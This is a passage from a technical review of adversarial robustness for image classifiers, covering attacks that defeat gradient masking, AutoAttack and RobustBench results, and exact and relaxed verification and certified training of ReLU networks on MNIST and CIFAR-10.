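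Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it past 0.7 turns another zero into a one. Because the code changes only at these jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but substituted a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps.

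The encoding's inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when they added adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the combined network had trained against a weak attack. The inventors' own results had already suggested a problem, since perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access left it at 80%.

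Some other defences change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient describes only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several draws before each step of the attack. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack when each defence was used alone.

| Defence | Images and limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 0% |
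| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 0% |
| Image clean-up, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet, Euclidean limit | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 5% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a similar idea | MNIST, Euclidean limit | 55% |
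| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 47% |

The two adversarial training methods were the ones that did not rely on masked gradients. The robustness claimed for cascade training was modest, and only at half the radius, where PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of PGD training below what its inventors had reported. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual symptoms of masking: one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the network that beat attacks with it, random sampling that finds errors where gradients do not, and accuracy that stays high at any radius. This evidence is respectable but limited, because however many attacks fail, a later one may still succeed and refute the defence.

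### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues had designed their attacks by hand for each defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it. They attributed PGD's failures to its fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and the habit of using no other kind of attack.

Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The large early steps explore the ball, and the smaller later ones search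 for higher loss near the best image found. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no answer, but the lead over the second class grows from 2 to 200, and that class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working in ordinary single precision rounds this to zero. The gradient then vanishes and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein saw this happen with a published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first and third scores:

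−(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5.

Scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same result. The attack is designed to raise this number, which is positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the new loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine target classes.
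- Square Attack, which alters square patches at random, keeps the changes that help and sees only the network's scores. It may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using several attacks gives a stricter test because they fail on different images. If one attack fools a network on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 80, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 20% when both are counted. Square Attack guards against masked gradients because it does not use gradients.

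The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size alone lowered this to 54.00%, the new loss alone to 50.47%, and both together to 48.53%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss is reliable for every network, and that switching between losses during one run helps. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD left an accuracy of 47.14% with cross-entropy, 46.62% with the logit margin, and 44.56% when it switched between them.

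Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. All but two had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Researchers still rely on AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of data leaks, uses it to measure robustness and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks.

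### RobustBench and attacks made to measure

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to test networks from many groups under the same conditions. Its CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (2017 recipe) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
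| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Manifold regularisation (2020) | 90.84% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Restricted hidden space (2019) | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR (2020) | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 2017 recipe's 44.04% is nearly identical to the MultiTargeted result and less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues first reported. Newer networks have since passed 70%, and the recipe now ranks 79th out of 99. Four later defences do little or no better than a network with no defence.

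AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The 2021 defence adds a layer based on differential equations to another group's adversarially trained network. Perturbations computed on that underlying network also worked against the full defence and cut its score by seven points. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts and Auto-PGD with one found many errors that the standard AutoAttack run had missed. RobustBench notes that AutoAttack may be unreliable for both defences. Croce and Hein had recommended it only as a minimum test. Even for the 2017 recipe, 44.04% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and finding the true value would require a verifier.

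### The MNIST network outside its ball

The MNIST network, with 88% accuracy under the best attacks, looked like the greater success, but it drew more criticism. Its first layer had become a set of thresholds on single pixels, which works well for black-and-white digits but perhaps not for much else. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested how well thresholding works without adversarial training. They trained an ordinary network on digits with every pixel rounded to black or white, and compared it with the network from the public challenge.

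They attacked the networks under three limits: the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2), and the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). The second figure in each cell is the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

| Limit | Ordinary network | Rounded pixels | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
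| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0%; 0.08 | 64%; 0.34 | 88%; 0.34 |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8%; 1.1 | 3%; 0.9 | 35%; 1.4 |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19%; 9 pixels | 38%; 11 pixels | 0%; 4 pixels |

Schott and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network was "not much better than simple input binarization". This is fair for the medians, which are equal under ℓ∞, but less so at the radius used in training, where adversarial training is ahead by 24 percentage points. Even there, rounding alone raises accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the success on MNIST comes from its unusually simple pixels.

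The adversarially trained network did worse under the other limits. Changing four well-chosen pixels was typically enough to fool it, fewer than it took to fool the ordinary network. Under the Euclidean limit, its accuracy was 88% against PGD but 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions. The median perturbation needed to fool it was 1.4, while a graph in the 2017 preprint had implied more than 5. Schott and colleagues could also turn random noise into images that the network classified as a digit with at least 90% confidence, though no person would see a digit in them.

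Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the challenge's limit of 0.3. Their attack keeps the sum of all pixel changes small, so it alters few pixels but may alter them a lot. They computed perturbations on three undefended networks and applied them to the adversarially trained one. At one setting, these perturbations fooled it on 94.5% of 1,000 test digits. The largest pixel change averaged 0.97, almost the full range from black to white. PGD could match this success rate only with a far larger total change, visible as noise all over the digit. Sharma and Chen argued that the largest pixel change is therefore a poor measure of what people notice.

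Repeating the training with larger radii did not help. At 0.3 the network still had 91.14% accuracy under attack, but at 0.4 its accuracy collapsed to 11.35% on altered and unaltered digits alike. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was presumably answering "1" every time. Above 0.5 a collapse is unavoidable, because the attacker can turn every digit grey, but the task may still be possible at 0.4. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that rounds the pixels and then picks the digit whose learned model best reproduces the image, and their attacks needed a median change of 0.44 to fool it. They conceded that its structure makes gradients hard to compute, which may have made it look more robust than it is.

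Mądry and colleagues can be defended against these criticisms because they specified the set of allowed perturbations before they trained anything, and named better measures of visual similarity as future work. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a test under different limits does not contradict a defence's original claim. This answers the criticism from Sharma and Chen, whose perturbations were three times the permitted size. It only partly answers the criticism from Schott and colleagues, because the preprint had also reported significant resistance to Euclidean perturbations, a claim Mądry and colleagues later withdrew. Since a real attacker does not have to stay within the specified limits, the argument offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to use such a classifier.

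### Planted labels as a test (2026)

Robust accuracy is an average, so it does not show how fragile the weakest images are. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposed looking for those images with a method from privacy research, in which testers plant records called canaries in the training data and check whether the trained model leaks them.

Jung and Szyller first train a reference network and use it to rank the training images by

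m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁,

where m is the logit margin between the correct class and the runner-up. This is the margin that would remain after the worst perturbation if the network were linear. They take the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest values, 1% of the training set, and relabel each as its runner-up class. Then they train a new network with PGD adversarial training on the altered dataset. For every canary on which this network has learned the false label, they run 20 steps of PGD towards the true one.

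The network learned 67.4% of the false labels. The attack restored the true label on 91.1% of those images within a radius of 8/255, and on 61.1% within 4/255. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.8% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. Robust accuracy was 51.3%, close to the 49.4% of a network trained without canaries (the falsely labelled images), so the usual test would not have revealed anything odd. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability, the attack restored the true labels of 64.3% of the canaries, while the ordinary attack had a success rate of 38.7%.

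The 91.1% and 36.8% figures measure different things. The ordinary attack pushes typical images away from a correct answer, while the audit takes images chosen for their fragility and pushes them from a mistake the testers planted back towards the correct answer. As a control, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar ranking score. The network misclassified 23.8% of these unaltered images as the runner-up, and the attack corrected 99.2% of those mistakes with smaller perturbations than the canaries had needed. The fragility therefore exists without relabelling, though relabelling makes it show up more often. The audit is useful for finding weak spots, but its results are no reason to revise the robust accuracy of the 2017 recipe.

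They also audited two kinds of network that come with a certified radius, within which the answer should not change. One kind uses random noise and the other uses computed bounds on the network's outputs. Canaries received much smaller certified radii than ordinary images. For the network with computed bounds, the radius averaged 2.3/255 for canaries and 11.7/255 for ordinary images, and about 4.6% of canaries received no certificate. But no attack restored a true label inside a certified radius.

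## Trying to prove that attack-trained networks are robust (2017 to 2026)

Attacks had set only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. A lower limit required proofs, which several groups tried to supply from 2017. They did well on small MNIST networks and much worse on larger ones.

### Encoding a network exactly

A verifier searches for the smallest logit margin in the ball. If the network were linear, this would be a linear program, the minimisation of a linear formula under linear limits, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The pixel limits are linear, and so are the weighted sums in each layer. The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute y = max(0, z). Each follows one of two linear rules, y = 0 when z is negative and y = z when z is positive.

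The verifier therefore first calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every z. In the first layer, as in a linear classifier, z can move by at most ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. Suppose z is 0.2 on the original image and the absolute weights add up to 4. At ε = 0.04, z stays between 0.04 and 0.36, so the unit always follows y = z and the verifier can treat it as linear. At ε = 0.1, z ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so the unit is unstable and the verifier has to allow for both rules.

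Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable unit exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable a:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or a = 1.

If a = 0, y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0 as well, y must be 0, and since y ≥ z, z cannot be positive. If a = 1, y ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z as well, y equals z, and since y ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed integer program, and general-purpose software for solving such programs has existed for decades.

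Once every a has a value, the problem is an ordinary linear program. But k unstable units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of values, which is 1,024 for ten units and about a billion for 30. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) note that the general problem is NP-complete, a result they credit to the inventors of Reluplex, an early verifier. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time. That is the worst case, and particular networks can be far easier.

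### The triangle relaxation and branch and bound

A verifier can avoid the combinations by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on y then meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these limits enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower sides. The whole problem is linear again, so one linear program gives a lower bound on the margin, though, as with any relaxation, the bound may be too low.

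Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, compare relaxations on a pair of units that also works well as an example here. Let two pixel changes δ₁ and δ₂ range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

2.5 − max(0, δ₁ + δ₂) − max(0, δ₁ − δ₂).

If both units are active, their outputs add up to 2δ₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, its output is also at most 2. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.5, and the prediction is safe. The triangles have l = −2 and u = 2, so they allow each output to be as large as z/2 + 1. The sum of the outputs can then reach δ₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the bound on the margin is −0.5. For instance, at δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, each unit outputs 1, but the triangles allow 1.5.

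Branch and bound combines this fast bound with the exact encoding. It splits the problem on one unstable unit, computes a bound for each half, and splits again only where the bound is still negative. In the example, it might start with the unit max(0, δ₁ + δ₂). Where that unit is inactive, the other can contribute at most 2, so the bound is 0.5, which proves this half. Where it is active, the bound is still −0.5. Splitting that half on max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) gives two cases with a bound of 0.5 each, which completes the proof with three cases instead of four. With hundreds of unstable units, stopping early in this way can avoid nearly all the computation.

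A search of this kind ends when it proves the image robust, finds a perturbation that causes an error, or runs out of time. If time runs out, the image counts against certified accuracy, whether or not such a perturbation exists.

### The first proofs on MNIST

Carlini and colleagues tested how much adversarial training increases the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, once normally and once with the 2017 adversarial training method. For each of ten test digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they found a perturbation with a strong gradient attack, then used Reluplex to look for a smaller one. They repeated the Reluplex step in a binary search until they knew the size of the smallest perturbation to within 0.001.

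Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. Over the 35 searches that finished on both, the smallest perturbation that fooled the network averaged 0.039 before adversarial training and 0.165 after it, a 4.2-fold increase. No future attack can overturn this result for those digits. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training made the network easier to fool, shrinking the smallest perturbation by an average of 12.8%.

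The experiment also tested how close the attack came to finding the smallest perturbations. On the adversarially trained network, the smallest perturbations were on average 11% smaller than those the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the view that gradient attacks are close to optimal. But in many cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because the gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest misclassified input. Starting the attack from random points did not help much.

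Tjeng and colleagues made exact verification practical for networks with thousands of units. Their verifier calculates the limits on each z only over the ball around the image being checked. It begins with quick interval calculations and solves linear programs only for units whose sign is still uncertain. On small MNIST networks, it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. They ran it on the whole MNIST test set, allowing up to 20 minutes per image. Some of their networks had been trained on PGD attacks and others on computed bounds on the loss.

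| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 | Trained on | Units (unstable) | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Attacks | 400 (55) | 90.97% | 90.26% | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional | Attacks | 4,804 (546) | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% | 136 s |
| Convolutional, same design | Bounds | 4,804 (121) | 95.89% | 95.62% | 3.5 s |

For the fully connected network, the verifier reached a definite result on every image, so the 90.26% figure is exact. PGD had missed errors on 71 of the 10,000 digits. This is the kind of guarantee hoped for in the 2017 work, and the network was trained on attacks, though with an added penalty on large weights in its first layer.

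The two convolutional networks have the same design and nearly the same accuracy under PGD, but the attack-trained one took almost 40 times as long to verify and had four to five times as many unstable units. Its 546 unstable units could give about 10¹⁶⁴ combinations, but the solver needed no splitting for at least half of the images and about 50,000 cases for the hardest. The best-known result from this work, the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, is for the bound-trained network. Both CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified were also trained on bounds.

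### A tighter relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues looked for a better relaxation than the triangle. Three conditions completely define a ReLU's output y for input z: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The equation contains products, which a linear program cannot handle, so the researchers replaced each product with a new variable and arranged these variables in a matrix. A matrix of actual products never has a negative eigenvalue, so they required that their matrix have none either. The result is a semidefinite program, which is slower to solve than a linear program but manageable at small sizes.

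The matrix condition links units that share inputs, while the triangles treat each unit separately. In the two-unit example, it limits the sum of the outputs to 1 + √2, about 2.41, instead of 3. The bound on the margin becomes 0.09, which proves the prediction safe without any splitting. The triangle is tighter for a single unit, but the semidefinite bound's advantage grows with the size of the layer. For a layer with n inputs and n units whose weights are randomly 1 or −1, the triangle bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n to the power 1.5.

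They tested the semidefinite program and the linear program on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, which they had trained on a mixture of ordinary and PGD losses. At ε = 0.1, PGD caused errors on 9% of 1,000 test digits. The semidefinite program proved that the error could not exceed 18%, while the linear program could not prove robustness for any digit. Each semidefinite proof took around 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

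Most of the digits that remained unproved were close to being misclassified. Their margin after the PGD attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the proved digits. Raghunathan and colleagues suggested that stronger attacks might succeed on many of them. A small margin would also make a robust digit harder to prove, because it leaves less room for slack in the relaxation.

### Sparser weights and fewer unstable units

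Another approach changes the network instead of the verifier. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng, Mądry and colleagues (2018) began with plain PGD training on a convolutional MNIST network and added one measure at a time. They used the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built, with a radius of 0.1.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Proved | Unstable units | Solving time |
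|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely switching units | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The network trained with plain PGD was so hard to verify that the verifier was run on only the first 100 digits, with an hour allowed for each. It proved 19 robust, found errors for 4 and left 77 undecided. For the other networks, it covered all 10,000 digits with a limit of two minutes each. Accuracy under PGD is nearly the same for every network in the table, so the rise in the proven share from 19% to 94% comes almost entirely from easier proofs, not greater robustness.

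The penalty on large weights made the biggest difference. It drives many weights to zero, which leaves fewer variables in each linear program. It also shrinks the sum of absolute weights that determines how far z can move. Adversarial training has a similar but weaker effect. This may explain why Reluplex had worked better on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, a result that had puzzled Carlini and colleagues.

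The stability penalty adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss for each unit. This term is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign and rises towards 1 when they have opposite signs. For example, a unit with limits of −1 and 3 gets 0.96, while one with limits of 1 and 3 gets almost −1. Training therefore pushes units to stay on one side of zero throughout the ball. At MNIST radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, adding the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times as fast as it was with sparser weights alone.

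On CIFAR-10 the penalty gave a speed-up of only 1.6 to 3.7 times. At the larger radius, 8/255, it raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggested that a network may need more unstable units to classify these images robustly. The penalty also relies on limits computed for every unit during training, so these networks no longer learned from attacks alone.

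### The limit of treating units separately

By 2019, many fast verifiers relaxed each ReLU separately, some with linear programs and others with quicker approximations. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that none of them can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation with the best limits it can supply for every unit. This also holds for methods that work on the dual problem, a reformulation that had seemed like it might give tighter bounds.

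To find out how good that best case is, they solved a separate linear program for each limit of each unit, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. All their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, each trained with PGD at the same radius used in the test. The mixed integer solver had up to an hour per digit.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Proved by mixed integer program | Proved by best triangle relaxation | Proved by fast approximation |
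|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
| 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |

On this network, which has only 200 hidden units, even the best triangle relaxation falls well short of the mixed integer solver at ε = 0.1, and the solver itself leaves many digits undecided. Larger radii make more units unstable, and every loose limit in one layer loosens the limits in the next. Branch and bound can overcome the barrier because it splits units into cases, and the semidefinite relaxation can because it considers units together. Salman and colleagues also noted that the barrier need not matter for a network trained for a particular relaxation.

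### Semidefinite proofs for larger networks

With standard software, the semidefinite relaxation would have needed about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) reduced the memory requirement so that it grew only in proportion to the number of activations.

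Their method attaches a non-negative multiplier to each inequality in the relaxation. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the margin, though most give a poor one. The program improves the multipliers by gradient steps until the bound is good enough, and each step takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. It only estimates the smallest eigenvalue it needs during the search, but computes it with an exact method for the final bound, because an estimate would not prove the bound. The method took up to three hours per image for a convolutional network on one graphics processor.

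| Network | ε | Unaltered | PGD | Proved, triangle | Proved, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 350 hidden units | 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, 200 hidden units | 0.1 | 96.8% | 84.0% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

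These figures cover 500 test images. None of the networks was trained to make verification easier, although some were trained on ordinary images as well as attacked ones. Raghunathan and colleagues had proved 82% for the network with 350 hidden units. Most of the improvement to 91.0% came from better starting limits for each unit. On the convolutional MNIST network, the rise from 0.4% to 87.8% shows that the triangle relaxation had failed to verify hundreds of digits that were robust.

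Results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging. The larger network had about 20,000 activations, twice as many as the smaller one. Its accuracy under PGD was 11 percentage points higher, but its certified accuracy was almost 7 points lower. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between the two measures widened further as networks grew.

### Seven-layer networks in 2026

Verifiers now run branch and bound on graphics processors and use faster bounds in place of most linear programs. This has not been enough for networks of the size now common in this research. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained seven-layer convolutional networks with ten-step PGD and a penalty on large weights, then ran a modern branch-and-bound verifier for up to ten minutes on each of the first 500 test images.

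| Images | ε | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved six of 500 images robust. The true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere between 1.2% and 73.26%. With the same time limit, the same verifier proved 64.4% of images robust for a network of the same design that De Palma had trained partly on bounds, so the low figure is due to the first network's training as well as its size.

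The drop from 39.6% in 2020 to 1.2% shows that better verifiers have not kept pace with better attack-trained networks. It does not show that verifiers have become worse, because De Palma's network is larger than the one Dathathri and colleagues tested and classifies 88% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74%. The semidefinite method could also spend three hours on an image.

### Missing proofs and hidden errors

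A low certified accuracy does not show how many of the unproved images are robust. The best evidence comes from networks for which an exact verifier either proved robustness or found an error on nearly every image. The table shows the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with the stability penalty. The middle column gives the share of images on which the verifier found no error, and the last column gives the share it proved robust. The difference between them is the share it left undecided.

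| Images | ε | Accuracy under 40-step PGD | No error found by verifier | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.98% | 89.79% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.05% | 81.70% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.92% | 47.79% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.78% | 22.74% | 20.27% |

At the smaller radii, accuracy under PGD was close to true robust accuracy. At least 99% of the digits that withstood PGD on MNIST at 0.1 were truly robust, as were at least 92% of the pictures that withstood it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At the larger radii, PGD missed many errors. On MNIST at 0.3, it failed to find an error that existed within the ball for more than 1,000 of the 10,000 digits. The stability penalty did not cause this gap, because the comparison network without the penalty also had 91.64% accuracy under PGD but at most 83.83% true robust accuracy.

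Tjeng and colleagues observed a likely reason in their bound-trained networks, where PGD failed most often when the nearest error was close to the edge of the ball. Fewer starting points lead to an error there. A network trained against attacks of a given radius may well have many of its nearest errors just inside that radius.

This weakens the conjecture that PGD finds nearly everything a gradient attack could find, but it does not show whether the conjecture holds for the 2017 MNIST network. That network was larger than these and had withstood four years of outside attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues called its true robustness an open question and hoped to answer it with a faster semidefinite solver.

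The small networks are only a rough guide to the seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks, because they had sparser weights and far lower clean accuracy. They suggest that most images that withstand a strong attack at 2/255 are robust but unproved, and that at 8/255 a larger share can be misclassified under perturbations the attack missed. AutoAttack should miss fewer of these perturbations than a single run of PGD. Nobody can check the extrapolation until a verifier finishes on the seven-layer networks.

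## Training on proved bounds instead of attacks (2018 to 2020)

Attack-trained networks were hard to verify, partly because attack training does nothing to make a network easy to bound. From late 2017, several groups trained networks by computing an upper bound on each image's worst-case loss over the ℓ∞ ball and adjusting the weights to lower that bound.

Training can lower an upper bound on the worst-case loss by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter, and both are useful. With an upper bound, the earlier rule for converting an average worst-case loss into a share of safe images gives a real guarantee. However, a loose bound penalises a network for errors it could never make, and training may reduce accuracy to lower that penalty.

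The bound must also be differentiable with respect to the weights, and it must be fast to compute because training recomputes it for every image on every pass through the data.

### The first schemes

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang derived a semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer and optimised it together with the weights. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the test error above 35%.

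Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, handled deeper networks. They constructed a convex set containing every final-layer output that an allowed perturbation can produce. Finding the worst point in that set requires solving a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, however, so they used a fixed rule to choose one instead of solving the program.

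Their proof can also be used to detect adversarial examples once the network is in use. If the predicted class provably stays the same within ε of an incoming image, that image cannot be an adversarial example within the radius, because the original would also lie within ε and have the same class. Flagging every image that lacks such a proof therefore catches all adversarial examples within the radius, along with some harmless images.

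Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) borrowed abstract interpretation, a technique for checking computer programs. They enclosed all the values a layer can produce in a simple geometric shape and followed the shape through the network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected the published results of both lines of work in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). The linear relaxation figures come from a faster 2018 version of Wong and Kolter's method, and the last figure for geometric shapes comes from a 2019 follow-up.

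| Images | ε | Linear relaxation: unaltered | Proved | Geometric shapes: unaltered | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 85.1% | 56.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.3% | 53.9% | 62.0% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.7% | 21.8% | 40.2% | 23.2% |

Both methods did well at the small radii and poorly at the large ones. Linear relaxations could also make training hundreds of times slower.

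### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, returned to the simplest shape, a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each unit. Mirman and colleagues had also used boxes, but Gowal and colleagues used a different loss and a more gradual training schedule.

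For a layer that computes Wz + b, it is easiest to describe the intervals of its inputs by their centres μ and radii r. The intervals of its outputs then have

centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This is the same calculation as for a linear classifier. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

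The sum max(0, x) + max(0, −x) from the earlier toy margin, with one pixel x between −1 and 1, shows why interval bounds can be loose. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so both units get centre 0 and radius 1, which is the interval [−1, 1]. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Adding them gives centre 1 and radius 1, so the upper limit is 2. The true sum is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The bound is too high because the intervals don't record which x produced each value, so the calculation allows both units to equal 1 at once.

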